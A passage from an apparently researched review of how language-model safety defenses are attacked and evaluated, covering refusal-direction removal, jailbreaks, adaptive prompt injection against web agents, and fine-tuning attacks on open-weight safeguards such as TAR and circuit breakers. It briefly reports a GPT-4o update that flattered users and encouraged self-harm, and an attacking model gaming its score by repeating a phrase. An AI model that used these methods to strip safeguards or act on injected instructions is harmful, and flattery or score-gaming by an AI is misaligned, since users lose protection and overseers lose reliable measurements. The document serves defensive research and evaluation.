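On HarmBench, the attack worked nearly as often on SEAM as on the ordinary model. The attacked SEAM model also kept its abilities, scoring 61.5% on MMLU compared with 63.0% before the attack, so it had not self-destructed. Supplying the start of the answer was a weaker attack on these models, raising SEAM's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench only from 1% to 10%. On a small Qwen model with SEAM, though, it raised the rate on BeaverTails from 1% to 34%.

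Two of TAR's results have different values in different parts of the paper. The higher value for HarmBench fits the other results better, because five randomly chosen variants of the attack already succeeded on 52% of the requests. The BeaverTails figures are consistent throughout.

The results in the "after" columns also come from more attempts. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 variants of the attack on each request and counted a success if any of them worked, whereas the "before" results involved no such search. This hardly affects the conclusion for SEAM, because a single variant, chosen in advance using other requests, succeeded on 58% of the BeaverTails requests.

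Against TAR, the best single variant reached only 6% on BeaverTails, about the same as no attack, so the 26% comes from repeated attempts. The successes must have been concentrated on certain requests, since 96 independent attempts with a 5% chance each would succeed on over 99% of requests. An attacker with a copy of the model can easily make 96 attempts, so 26% is a fair estimate of what they could achieve, but it overstates how much a single edit weakens TAR.

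The evidence for TAR's apparent advantage over SEAM is fairly weak. In smaller models defended with TAR, removing the refusal direction succeeded on 16% of BeaverTails requests with Llama and 76% with Gemma. In another experiment on the 8B Llama, with a different judge and other BeaverTails requests, the same attack succeeded on 83% with TAR, 98% with SEAM and 99% with neither defense. TAR also lowered the MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4% before any attack.

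Kuo and colleagues trained both defenses themselves. They used the version of TAR that protects refusals, with simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps instead of 64, so their results are weak evidence about the version that suppresses knowledge of biology. Their attacks involve no fine-tuning, so the results don't refute TAR's claim to resist it. But they show that a threat model limited to fine-tuning omits attacks that anyone who downloads the weights can run with little compute. A version of the study for ICML 2026, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, concludes that current defenses haven't moved beyond "shallow alignment". This conclusion fits SEAM, which left the harmful knowledge in place.

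The weakness extends beyond these two defenses. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, an ICML 2026 workshop study, tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, and SafeLM, a small model whose developers had built safety into its pretraining. One attack used prompts and supplied the start of the answer, while the other removed refusal from the model's internal representations. Harmful responses increased substantially. The SafeLM result is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' suspicion that work on the pretraining data protects knowledge better than it protects behavior. The study recommends testing a model against changes to prompts, representations and weights before release.

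### Training against the edit

Kuo and colleagues propose a partial remedy called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). Abliteration is a common name for removing the refusal direction. During training, ART finds the layer where abliteration exposes harmful answers the most and simulates it there. It then adjusts the original weights to make harmful answers less likely in the edited model. TAR uses the same approach against simulated fine-tuning.

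On a small Gemma model, ART lowered the attack's success rate from 93% to 49% when used alone, from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM, and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR. ART alone raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%, but adding it to TAR lowered them from 13.5% to 5%.

On the 8B Llama model, ART alone reduced the success rate of removing the refusal direction from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning, which still succeeded 77% of the time. Combining TAR and ART reduced the success rate to 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for removing the refusal direction. Defenders can therefore combine protections against different attacks, but both rates remain high. Kuo and colleagues tested ART only with the same kinds of attack they had used before, so we don't know how well it would resist an attack designed for it.

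## What makes a language-model defense harder to test than an image classifier?

In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since researchers turned from image classifiers to language models. The team includes Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who both worked on the re-tests of image-classifier defenses.

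Some of these differences make a flawed test more likely, which strengthens the case, already clear from the record of broken image defenses, for distrusting a defense that has survived its first tests. Other differences change what the attacker can do or give the defender an option that image classifiers lack, so results on images are less useful for predicting how a language-model defense will perform.

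### Deciding whether an attack worked

If an altered picture of a cat makes a classifier answer "dog", a computer can confirm the error by comparing two labels. For a jailbreak, someone has to decide whether the answer is harmful, and "harmful" has no formal definition. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that published studies apply different standards. Some count any answer that isn't an explicit refusal as a successful attack, some require a real attempt to answer, and some require an answer that serves the harmful purpose. A reply that agrees to provide a dangerous recipe but contains nothing useful therefore counts as a successful attack in one study and a failed one in another.

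Maple and colleagues score each response from 0 to 2 on two scales: whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and whether it helps someone carry it out. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe, so a response that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it is unsafe. When nine people rated the same 40 responses, their agreement on whether a response was unsafe was 0.88, where 1 is perfect, but their agreement on the two scales was only 0.54 and 0.63.

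Unlearning has become similarly vague. It originally meant removing the influence of one training example, and it succeeded if the resulting model was indistinguishable from one that had never seen the example. Defenses such as RMU and TAR try to remove a whole subject, which is spread over many documents and overlaps with ordinary biology. Rando and colleagues point out that the original definition doesn't cover this.

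People can't read every answer in a large test, so testers use language models as judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such judges with human labels for 6,642 responses from models under attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The HarmBench judge correctly labeled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of the answers from a larger Gemma model.

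However, the study's human labelers saw only responses that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful, and they agreed with that judge on 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but its other figures fit the counts.) The results therefore show how accurate the judges are on answers that look harmful, and including obvious refusals would have raised their accuracy.

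*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labeled answers and got much better results. The best judge, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers them. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. JailbreakBench's judge matched them on 85.5% of the second set, but more than a third of the answers it labeled successful jailbreaks were not. Mu worked alone on small datasets, and each came from the team behind one of the judges, although JADES did best on both.

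Even a judge that is accurate on such a dataset can overstate an attack's success when the attack makes many attempts. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and the attack collects 100 answers to each request. The chance of at least one false alarm per request is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this effect with best-of-N, an attack that sampled up to 10,000 answers per request. In one comparison, best-of-N looked like the strongest attack, but after correction for false alarms it was the weakest.

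The same error could have inflated the 100% success rate in Schwinn and Geisler's re-test of circuit breakers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that circuit breakers may confuse judges even more, because they make a model produce garbled text, but it didn't test this.

Judges can also make a defense look better than it is. Rando and colleagues give the example of a defense that filters answers with a model similar to the judge. Such a defense can get a nearly perfect score without stopping the attacks that the judge misses. A successful attack within the agreed limits was enough to show that an image classifier could be fooled, but a reported break of a language model also has to be checked.

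### Prompts have no natural limit

Image researchers limited how much an attacker could change each pixel because a large change to the picture could also change the correct label. A language model should never give a harmful answer, whatever the prompt, so researchers usually let the attacker write anything, including role-play, long dialogues and strings of nonsense.

This choice is realistic, but it removes the scale that testers used to compare image defenses. They could plot accuracy against the size of the permitted change, or test two defenses at the same limit of 8/255. With prompts, testers have no obvious way to tell whether adding a twenty-word story is a larger change than adding ten random symbols. Some successful attacks are also trivial. Rando and colleagues note that an attacker who asks a model to repeat a harmful text has not exposed a meaningful weakness.

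Researchers could artificially limit the attack, for instance by allowing only a fixed-length prefix before the request. Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens gives about 10^102 prefixes of twenty tokens. Nobody could try them all, but different testers would at least be searching the same set.

Adversarial training and randomized smoothing, the defenses that held up best on images, both start from a defined set of allowed changes. Language-model defenders can't rely on these methods because there is no such limit on prompts. Latent adversarial training bounds changes to the model's activations, but that bound doesn't define a set of prompts. The comparison with image classifiers is therefore weaker for the defenses that succeeded than for those that failed.

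### Searching through text

A gradient reliably predicts the effect of small changes only. Suppose an attacker wants to lower the score (e − 1)², where e is currently 0. The score is 1 and its slope is −2, so increasing e slightly should help. If e is a pixel value, the attacker can move it to 0.1, which lowers the score to 0.81. If e represents a token and the only other token has the value 3, the slope predicts that switching will lower the score by 6, but the score rises to 4.

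An attack such as GCG uses gradients to suggest replacement tokens, but it has to run the model to find out which ones work. Rando and colleagues describe this kind of search as extremely inefficient and close to random. Text attacks also tend to have a less direct objective. An image attack usually pushes the classifier toward a wrong label, which is what the attacker wants, while a text attack often aims only for a compliant opening to the model's response, which doesn't guarantee a harmful answer.

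Partly for these reasons, people often find better attacks on language models than automated methods do. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), expert testers used an ordinary chat window to attack models protected by four defenses. They succeeded markedly more often than six automated attacks, and also recovered biosecurity knowledge from a model treated with RMU. Their attacks succeeded in 537 conversations. The testers could continue a conversation over several turns, which few automated attacks of the time could do, so the comparison doesn't show how much of their advantage came from ingenuity. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues also found that human testers were more successful than automated attacks.

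Adversarial training needs new attacks for every batch, and human testers are far too slow to supply them. A defender who trains against weaker automated attacks instead may repeat the mistake made with thermometer encoding. An automated test that finds no successful attacks is also weaker evidence of robustness than it would be for an image classifier.

The difficulty is much smaller for an attacker who has the model's weights. Embeddings, activations and weights are all continuous, so the attacker can follow gradients through them much as through pixels. Latent-space defenses therefore resemble image defenses more than defenses that only have to withstand typed prompts do. The re-tests found faults familiar from image defenses, such as a weak optimizer in the tests of circuit breakers and extremely large gradients in TAR.

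### Closed services change, and open weights can be changed

Developers often update closed language models without announcing it, and may add filters that outsiders can't inspect. If an attack stops working, a tester may not know whether the model, a filter or chance is responsible. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out closed models because companies change or withdraw them without notice. It also reports that submitting harmful requests often led to suspended accounts.

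Open weights solve this problem, since everyone can test the same model, but they give the attacker strictly more power. Let h(x, θ) measure how harmful a model's answer is to a prompt x when its weights are θ. An attacker with access only to the chat window can choose x. Someone who has downloaded the model can also replace θ with other weights θ′, and

max over x and θ′ of h(x, θ′) ≥ max over x of h(x, θ).

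An attacker who can change a model's weights can do at least as much as one who can only change the prompt, because the first attacker may leave the weights as they are. A safeguard for open weights therefore has to withstand every prompt attack, as well as every combination of a prompt and a change to the model. In re-tests of TAR, a different prompt format and further training each exposed knowledge that the defense was supposed to suppress.

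Someone who retrains a language model usually wants to remove its safeguards while keeping it capable. This threat has no real counterpart in the history of image classifiers. An attacker who could retrain an image classifier would make it inaccurate, so protecting it against retraining would have been pointless.

Rando and colleagues estimate that a search over weights often involves a thousand times as many dimensions as a search over inputs. The ratio can be much higher, since a model with eight billion parameters has about 2.6 million times as many weights as a CIFAR-10 image has color values (3,072). The extra dimensions don't necessarily make the attack harder, because many small changes can add up, as they did for the linear classifier. But the evaluator has to search the weights without ruining the model.

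The path that fine-tuning takes depends on the training data, the learning rate and its schedule, the optimizer, the number of steps and the random seed. Five datasets, five learning rates, four schedules, three optimizers and five seeds make 1,500 different attacks. The defense has failed if any one of them restores the dangerous behavior, but an evaluator who tries twenty may miss it. For example, the attack on TAR became reliable after a change to the learning-rate schedule.

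Even the length of an attack is hard to compare. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that defense papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while the best defenses lasted only several hundred steps when outsiders tested them. But each step can use a batch of examples, so 10,000 examples in batches of 32 make only about 310 steps. The contrast may therefore be smaller than it looks, though TAR's developers did reduce their claim from thousands of steps to hundreds.

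Missing a fault in testing also has more lasting consequences when a model's weights are open. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI returned to an earlier version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, according to Casper and colleagues. A developer can publish a corrected version of such a model or stop distributing it, but people can keep using and sharing the copies they have.

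The developer therefore has to find the fault before the release. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages, starting, for example, with a small group of testers, so that developers can watch for problems and still change their plans. A staged release gives testers more time, but the final release still can't be undone.

### Do these difficulties justify the pessimism?

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their position, including that the field has finally moved from toy problems to real ones. On this view, limits on pixel changes never described attackers realistically, and researchers who study unrestricted prompts are working on what people actually do. The new problems may look harder only because nobody has simplified them.

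Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating an attack is useful when the possible harm is clear, even if nobody can define the harm exactly. But they argue that scientific progress needs narrower, precisely stated problems, and that if the field can't solve those, it has little hope of solving the broader one. Their argument is stronger for testing than for defenses, because a fixed limit on how much an attacker could change an image let researchers prove that defenses had failed, but didn't ensure that the surviving defenses would help against other threats.

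A more technical objection is that preventing a behavior everywhere may be easier than classifying correctly. An image classifier must recognize guacamole and also never mistake a cat for it. A language model only has to avoid certain answers, such as instructions for making explosives, in every context. A defender might therefore find the internal signs of such an answer and block them, as circuit breakers try to do.

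Rando and colleagues argue that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so it is hard even to define what the model must never say. They also recall that adversarial images seemed detectable until attackers took the detectors into account. The same thing happened to JBShield, which looks for signs of jailbreaks in a model's activations. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) added the detector to the objective of a GCG attack. The attack succeeded up to 53.4% of the time on Llama 3 8B, in settings where JBShield's inventors had reported 0%.

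The same study offers some support for the optimists. Its new detector, RTV, flags prompts whose 15 measurements along the refusal direction differ too much from those of harmless prompts. An attacker has to suppress refusal while keeping these measurements normal, and the two aims conflict. The team's strongest attack, designed with full knowledge of the detector, succeeded only 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. But the team was testing its own defense, and several image defenses also survived their inventors' adaptive attacks.

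Data filtering, which removes dangerous material from a model's training data, is better evidence for this objection. It is possible because a chatbot can answer most questions without knowing how to make a biological weapon, whereas an image classifier has to learn what cats look like to recognize them. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted far more fine-tuning than models that still had the knowledge but were given a safeguard to hide it. Image defenders had no similar option, so their failures are little evidence about whether filtering works. Filtering does work poorly against harms that need no special knowledge.

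Other critics argue that no single defense has to be perfect if a company combines several. Three filters that each stop 90% of attacks let only 0.1% through if they fail independently, but 10% if the same attacks get past all three. Rando and colleagues agree that layered systems have clearly protected users, but warn that complicated and secret systems prevent the reproducible adaptive tests that would show which of these cases applies. They add that past security failures show the danger of keeping researchers from examining a system.

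With layered defenses, a company that runs its own service can suspend an account after a few suspicious requests, an advantage that tests of image classifiers usually ignored. An attack that needs 10,000 attempts may then be impractical even if it works in a laboratory. Suspending accounts doesn't help when the model's weights are open. Casper and colleagues call external filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model, which leaves only the safeguards in the weights.

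Rando and colleagues see little improvement in how newer models withstand the worst attack, though they think these models may be harder to attack on average. They add that poor tests make any progress hard to measure. Most models still produce harmful answers under attack, and a rare successful attack becomes more serious as models become more capable.

For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues applied known jailbreaks, without adapting them, to eight open-weight models. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack, an increase of 7.6 percentage points. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the increase was 19.8 points. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller increase as evidence of safer models, because the models, requests, attacks and judges had all changed.

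Three of the larger models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe responses to attack prompts than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may be robust, may have failed to understand the attack prompts, or may have refused because they recognized the form of a jailbreak. The judges may also have made mistakes. Whatever the reason, the rates of unsafe responses under attack can't represent the worst case, because a real attacker could send the plain request instead.

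## Which lessons about testing were adopted, and which mistakes were repeated?

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve language-model defenses with adaptive attacks, whereas the MLCommons benchmark uses static jailbreaks. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defenses were near zero.

The testers used four kinds of attack: gradient-based search, reinforcement learning (in which a language model learns to write better attacks from the scores of its earlier attempts), a search that repeatedly alters the most promising prompts, and attacks written by people. More than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. The testers used only the kinds of attack they expected to work on each defense. The new attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defenses, and the reinforcement-learning attack on circuit breakers succeeded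 on 100% of HarmBench requests. The testers checked successful attacks by hand, so errors by an automatic judge are unlikely to explain these results.

The results varied more than the headline suggests. On a prompt-injection benchmark, a standard static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, with or without a defense. The automated search succeeded 75% of the time with no defense, 47% when delimiters marked the trusted text, and 49% with a filter called PIGuard. The filter also cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 72% to 54%. The fall from 75% to 47% doesn't fit well with Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that prompt-based defenses add no robustness, though they expect a larger search to succeed more often.

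At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. But the figure for people pools everyone who tried a scenario, whereas the search ran once. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The result is a good reason to include many human testers, but it doesn't show that a typical tester beats the search.

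### Is testing worse than it was a decade ago?

Nasr and colleagues write that adaptive testing of language-model defenses is "strictly worse" than testing in adversarial machine learning was a decade earlier. They cite papers that reuse fixed sets of prompts or run generic attacks without adapting them, but don't count how many papers do this.

In 2015, a decade before the paper on the twelve language-model defenses, Papernot and colleagues had only just proposed defensive distillation. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that even in 2017 almost no new image defenses were tested with adaptive attacks, so testing in 2025 could hardly have been worse than it was then. It may well have been worse than in 2020, when nearly all new image defenses had some adaptive test. Some of the twelve language-model defenses had one too. Data Sentinel's developers, for example, had tried adaptive attacks on their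 prompt-injection detector and reported that it missed almost none of them.

The claim is more convincing as a point about testers' tools than about their effort. By 2018, anyone testing an image classifier could use projected gradient descent, which was dependable and took little compute. Even conscientious language-model testers still have no automated attack that is as dependable.

They also explain the failure of circuit breakers by grouping them with two defenses against prompt injection, as methods that train against existing attacks. They compare all three to image classifiers trained on a fixed set of adversarial examples. But circuit breakers train a model on harmful answers, not on jailbreaks. *TamperBench* describes the method as disrupting harmful internal circuits, and Casper and colleagues class it with methods that add noise to activations.

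The label doesn't change the 100% success rate, but it affects what a defender should do next. If circuit breakers had failed because their training included too few attacks, adding more might help. Zou and colleagues' own experiments suggest a different weakness, since a version trained on one category of harm sometimes gave little protection against others. Nasr and colleagues are right that circuit-breaker training includes no search for the worst case, the step that made adversarial training on images more robust.

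### Threat models and tailored attacks

Language-model researchers now often state a threat model, so that readers know which attackers the results cover. Carlini and colleagues asked image researchers to do this in 2019. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) specifies an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. This attacker can retrain an open-weight model but can't build an equally good one from scratch.

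*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) is similarly precise about the attacker. It tests defenses for web agents, which are language models that browse and click on a user's behalf. The attacker controls a pop-up and the page behind it, and tries to make the agent sign in, grant a permission or download a file there. The attacker knows the defense's prompts and decision rules but not its weights, can't change the user's task, and gets up to ten rounds of feedback.

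Zhang and colleagues also tailored the attack to each defense by refining the pop-ups separately against it. Across 21 defense configurations, the agents completed the attacker's goal about 92% of the time on average. The team determined success from page addresses, the agents' actions and server logs, which avoids the errors of a language-model judge.

The papers that introduced the defenses had been less consistent. According to Zhang and colleagues, WARD had hardened its detector against adaptive changes to text. WebAgentGuard tested one fixed instruction aimed at its guard, and DeAction did not consider tailored attacks.

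Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, found a similar gap in defenses that work outside the model. A separate program checks each action against fixed rules, for example to block a payment that an untrusted email requested. They write in the abstract that every such defense has been validated only on static benchmarks. This is too strong, because they later mention that the inventors of Progent had built adaptive attacks against part of their system, one of the best-known of these defenses. But they found no standard adaptive test that outsiders had applied across these systems.

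Narisetty and colleagues then tested Progent themselves with a small open-weight model. Progent reduced the average success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the team's adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The difference between the static and adaptive attacks may be chance, but an adaptive attack that does worse than static ones is a weak test, because an attacker who knows the defense can always reuse a static attack. The team calls the result a single small-scale data point and leaves stronger attacks to later work.

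Fixed rules may well be harder to defeat than a trained detector, because the attacker has to get a harmful action past them, not just fool a classifier. But like other external safeguards, they can't replace a latent-space defense in an open-weight model.

### Tuned attacks and repeated runs

The re-tests of circuit breakers, by Schwinn and Geisler, and of TAR showed how much a better optimizer and different training settings, respectively, can matter. *TamperBench* applies this lesson by trying 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack. It covers 21 open-weight models and nine attacks, which makes 7,560 trials in all. The attacks are eight kinds of fine-tuning, two of them on harmless data, and one attack on the model's internal representations.

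The team scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For each pair, it reported the most harmful result among attacks that lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by at most a tenth. Without this limit, the search for the most harmful version of one Qwen model found one whose accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%.

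Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended Llama 3 8B reached 0.88, while TAR's highest score was 0.76. However, TAR had reduced accuracy on MMLU-Pro from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Some of its apparent protection may therefore come from the model being less able to give useful answers, including harmful ones.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose a different way to measure tampering, which follows a model throughout the attack instead of looking only at the end. Let S(t) be the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong after t training steps, and C(t) its average accuracy on three tests of general ability. The tamper-resistance integral is

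TRI = ∫₀ᵀ S(t) · C(t) dt,

where T is the length of the attack. The published values are all below 1, so they are evidently averages over the run, meaning the integral divided by T.

Suppose two models begin with S = 0.7 and C = 0.6, a product of 0.42. In both, the attack eventually lowers S to 0.3, which reduces the product to 0.18. If this happens after 400 of 500 steps in one model and after 50 in the other, their average products over the attack are 0.37 and 0.20. A test after the last step would give 0.18 for both.

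Dahlgren and Muhamed compared eleven models. Llama 3 scored 0.321 with latent adversarial training and 0.297 with circuit breakers, while an undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316. These differences are too small to rank the three, because each test had only 100 questions. Two small undefended models scored highest. The integral doesn't distinguish a model that resists relearning biology from one that was never good at it.

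TAR came last, with 0.145 in the main table and 0.161 in the text. Its average error rate on biology was 91.7%, so it answered about 8% of the questions correctly, while guessing would give 25%. Its average on the general tests was 14.4%. These low scores suggest that the model often failed to give a valid answer, so the high error rate is poor evidence that it had lost its knowledge of biology. *TamperBench* likewise found that about 8 percentage points of TAR's loss on MMLU-Pro came from answers in the wrong format.

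The two test suites also differ in how they score an attack that destroys the model's general ability. *TamperBench* doesn't count it as a success for the attacker, while *TamperTest* lowers the model's resistance score. A self-destructing defense such as SDD could therefore succeed in one suite and fail in the other. Dahlgren and Muhamed mostly used one set of training settings. They report that the integral changed little when they varied those settings, but the earlier re-test of TAR is a reason for caution.

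Automated attacks can also score well without achieving the attacker's goal. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, a defense against prompt injection, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score but revealed little about the defense. They advise testers to read a sample of the attacks rather than rely on the score alone.

Researchers have been slower to repeat each attack with different random seeds. *TamperBench* varies the attack settings, which gives the attacker many chances but doesn't isolate the effect of the seed. Narisetty and colleagues averaged over three runs, although the defense's worst run matters more to someone who relies on it. Zloczower and colleagues ran their three-epoch attacks with a single seed.

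Some developers publish the effect of repeated attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would have been 38% after ten attempts and over 99% after a hundred, so some targets were evidently much harder to attack than others. The single-attempt rate alone would have made the model look much safer than it was, but extrapolating from it would have exaggerated the risk.

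### Open models, re-tests and common test suites

Academic teams have largely accepted the advice to release their code and models. *TamperBench* could test five defended versions of Llama 3 because their developers had published the weights. Using the original weights rules out the possibility that a defense failed because the testers rebuilt it badly. Companies have been less open. Google's Model Armor, one of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke, is proprietary, so outsiders can test it but can't examine how it works.

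Inviting people to attack a defense takes more than publishing its weights. Nasr and colleagues suggest that designers also provide a simple way to enter prompts by hand, since people may find weaknesses that automated attacks miss. The RepNoise and TAR teams answered their critics' questions, which made the re-test of those defenses fairer. But Casper and colleagues report that some major developers of open-weight models don't consistently give researchers legal protection, and that some restrict good-faith safety tests through license terms or technical obstacles.

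Common test suites began to appear in 2025. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) estimates a model's usable dangerous knowledge by multiplying its accuracy on WMDP by the fraction of dangerous requests it complies with. For example, a model that answers 70% of the WMDP questions correctly but complies with only 10% of dangerous requests would score 0.07. If removing its safeguards raised compliance to 90% and left its knowledge unchanged, it would score 0.63. The safety gap is the difference between the two scores, 0.56.

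They made their software tune the fine-tuning attack automatically because of the re-tests of RepNoise and TAR. They tested models from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters and found that the gap grew with model size. Larger models contain more knowledge, so their safeguards have more to block. Safeguards therefore matter most on large models, where a defense that works only on small ones would fail.

None of these suites plays the role that RobustBench does for image classifiers. They use different scores and omit many kinds of tampering. Casper and colleagues mention pruning (deleting some of the weights), storing the weights with less precision, and merging two models. A shared suite can also become another static test. If developers tune a defense until it passes, they need a new attack to find out whether it protects against anything else. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues warn defenders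 against using their attacks as a target.

### What developers test before releasing weights

Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, by trying to make it as dangerous as they could. They first trained it to comply with harmful requests, which reduced its refusal rate to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. They then used further reinforcement learning, with tools such as a web browser, to improve its performance in biology and cybersecurity.

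Wallace and colleagues had a different aim from the defenses discussed so far. They assumed that a capable attacker would remove gpt-oss's refusals and asked how dangerous the model would then be, without claiming that it resists tampering. With this approach, a developer doesn't need to know whether a safeguard can withstand the best attack, but the result still depends on how well the testers bring out the model's dangerous abilities.

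After the additional training, gpt-oss did slightly better than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's own biology tests and worse on the others. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk. In four tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1, another open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add little to the risk from models that people could already download.

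OpenAI had not given the rival models the same training as gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated them and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, and outsiders can't repeat the tests on the retrained weights because it didn't release them. The finding also applies only to a comparison with the models of mid-2025, so it can't justify releasing a more capable model later.

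This test was unusual. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language-model families released between January and October 2025. Only the documentation for gpt-oss described a test of tampering, and none described training a model to resist it. Casper and colleagues point out that developers may have run tests without mentioning them. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, Meta says that it evaluated Llama models for risks from biological and other weapons, but it doesn't publish the methods or results.

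It is harder to tell whether practice improved in 2026. The August 2026 version of the same study by Casper and colleagues still lists gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model with published fine-tuning tests from before its release, but this comes from the earlier survey and doesn't show what the developers of newer models did.

The advice on testing has clearly changed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires tests under malicious fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) calls such tests necessary before release. It also lists other changes that testers should consider, including edits to activations and merging with other models. These documents are evidence that experts have accepted the lesson, but they don't show whether developers have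 acted on it.

### Limiting the claim

After the re-test, the TAR team reduced its claim from resistance to thousands of training steps to resistance to hundreds. *TamperBench* supports limiting claims in this way. It tuned two defenses, Booster and a version of TAR, against a deliberately weak attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. On one Qwen model, Booster lowered the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, neither defense kept the score below 0.82 on any model. A claim about accidental damage or a very limited attacker might therefore be justified even when a general claim of tamper resistance is not.

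People who report attacks should limit their claims too. Narisetty and colleagues write in their abstract that adaptive attacks broke twelve defenses with over 90% success. But Nasr and colleagues had claimed that rate only for most of the twelve, and their search reached 71% success against PIGuard with a leading Google model.

The table shows how far language-model researchers and developers have adopted each rule. The last column is a judgment based on these examples, not a measured rate.

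| Rule | Example of adoption | Example of neglect | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a threat model | Wallace and colleagues specify the attacker's skills and budget | Zou and colleagues left it unclear whether circuit breakers should stop embedding-space attacks | Common |
| Design the attack for the defense | Zhang and colleagues refined pop-ups against each defense | The inventors of DeAction did not consider tailored attacks | Uneven |
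| Check that the optimizer works | *TamperBench* tries 40 combinations of settings per attack | The original search against circuit breakers missed many harmful answers | Improving |
| Repeat runs | The TAR team now uses three seeds | Zloczower and colleagues used one | Uneven |
| Release code and weights | Inventors published five defended models that *TamperBench* tested | Google's Model Armor is proprietary | Common among academics |
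| Invite re-tests | The RepNoise and TAR teams helped their critics | Some developers restrict safety tests of their models | Limited |
| Use a common test suite | Dombrowski and colleagues and others published toolkits | The suites disagree about what counts as resistance | Early |
| Limit the claim | The TAR team now claims hundreds of steps | The published circuit-breaker paper kept its original figures | Uneven |

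### Why the re-tests give no overall failure rate

Nasr and colleagues found serious weaknesses in all twelve defenses they tested, which were well-known examples of several techniques. Qi and colleagues picked RepNoise and TAR because their inventors had made clear claims. Neither team drew a random sample from all published defenses, so their results don't show that every defense fails.

Nasr and colleagues also left out a type of defense that would probably have done well. In systems such as CaMeL, the model plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so injected instructions can't change the plan. Nasr and colleagues explain that their attack would inevitably fail in most of the selected scenarios, and that such defenses work for only a limited set of tasks. The explanation is reasonable, although five of the fourteen researchers had helped develop CaMeL. Still, leaving out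 cases in which an attack can't succeed raises its success rate.

Publication can add to the bias, because a successful attack makes a more interesting paper than a failed one. Suppose researchers re-test twenty defenses and break ten. If they publish all ten successes but only one of the failures, readers will see ten broken defenses out of eleven, or 91%, although the true share is 50%. Nobody knows how many failed attacks on language-model defenses remain unpublished. The Progent result shows that some get published, but that test was small and its attack was weak.

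The failures still matter despite this selection bias, because researchers tend to re-test defenses that others take seriously, and there is no obvious reason to expect less prominent ones to be stronger. *TamperBench* also avoids part of the bias by applying the same attacks to a whole group of models and reporting every result, but its choice of defenses still depended on which ones had public weights or could be rebuilt.

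The re-tests give strong reasons to distrust a very low attack success rate when a paper obtained it with static prompts or a poorly tuned search. They don't give the probability that a new defense, properly tested by outsiders, will fail.

### Publishing attacks on models that can't be recalled

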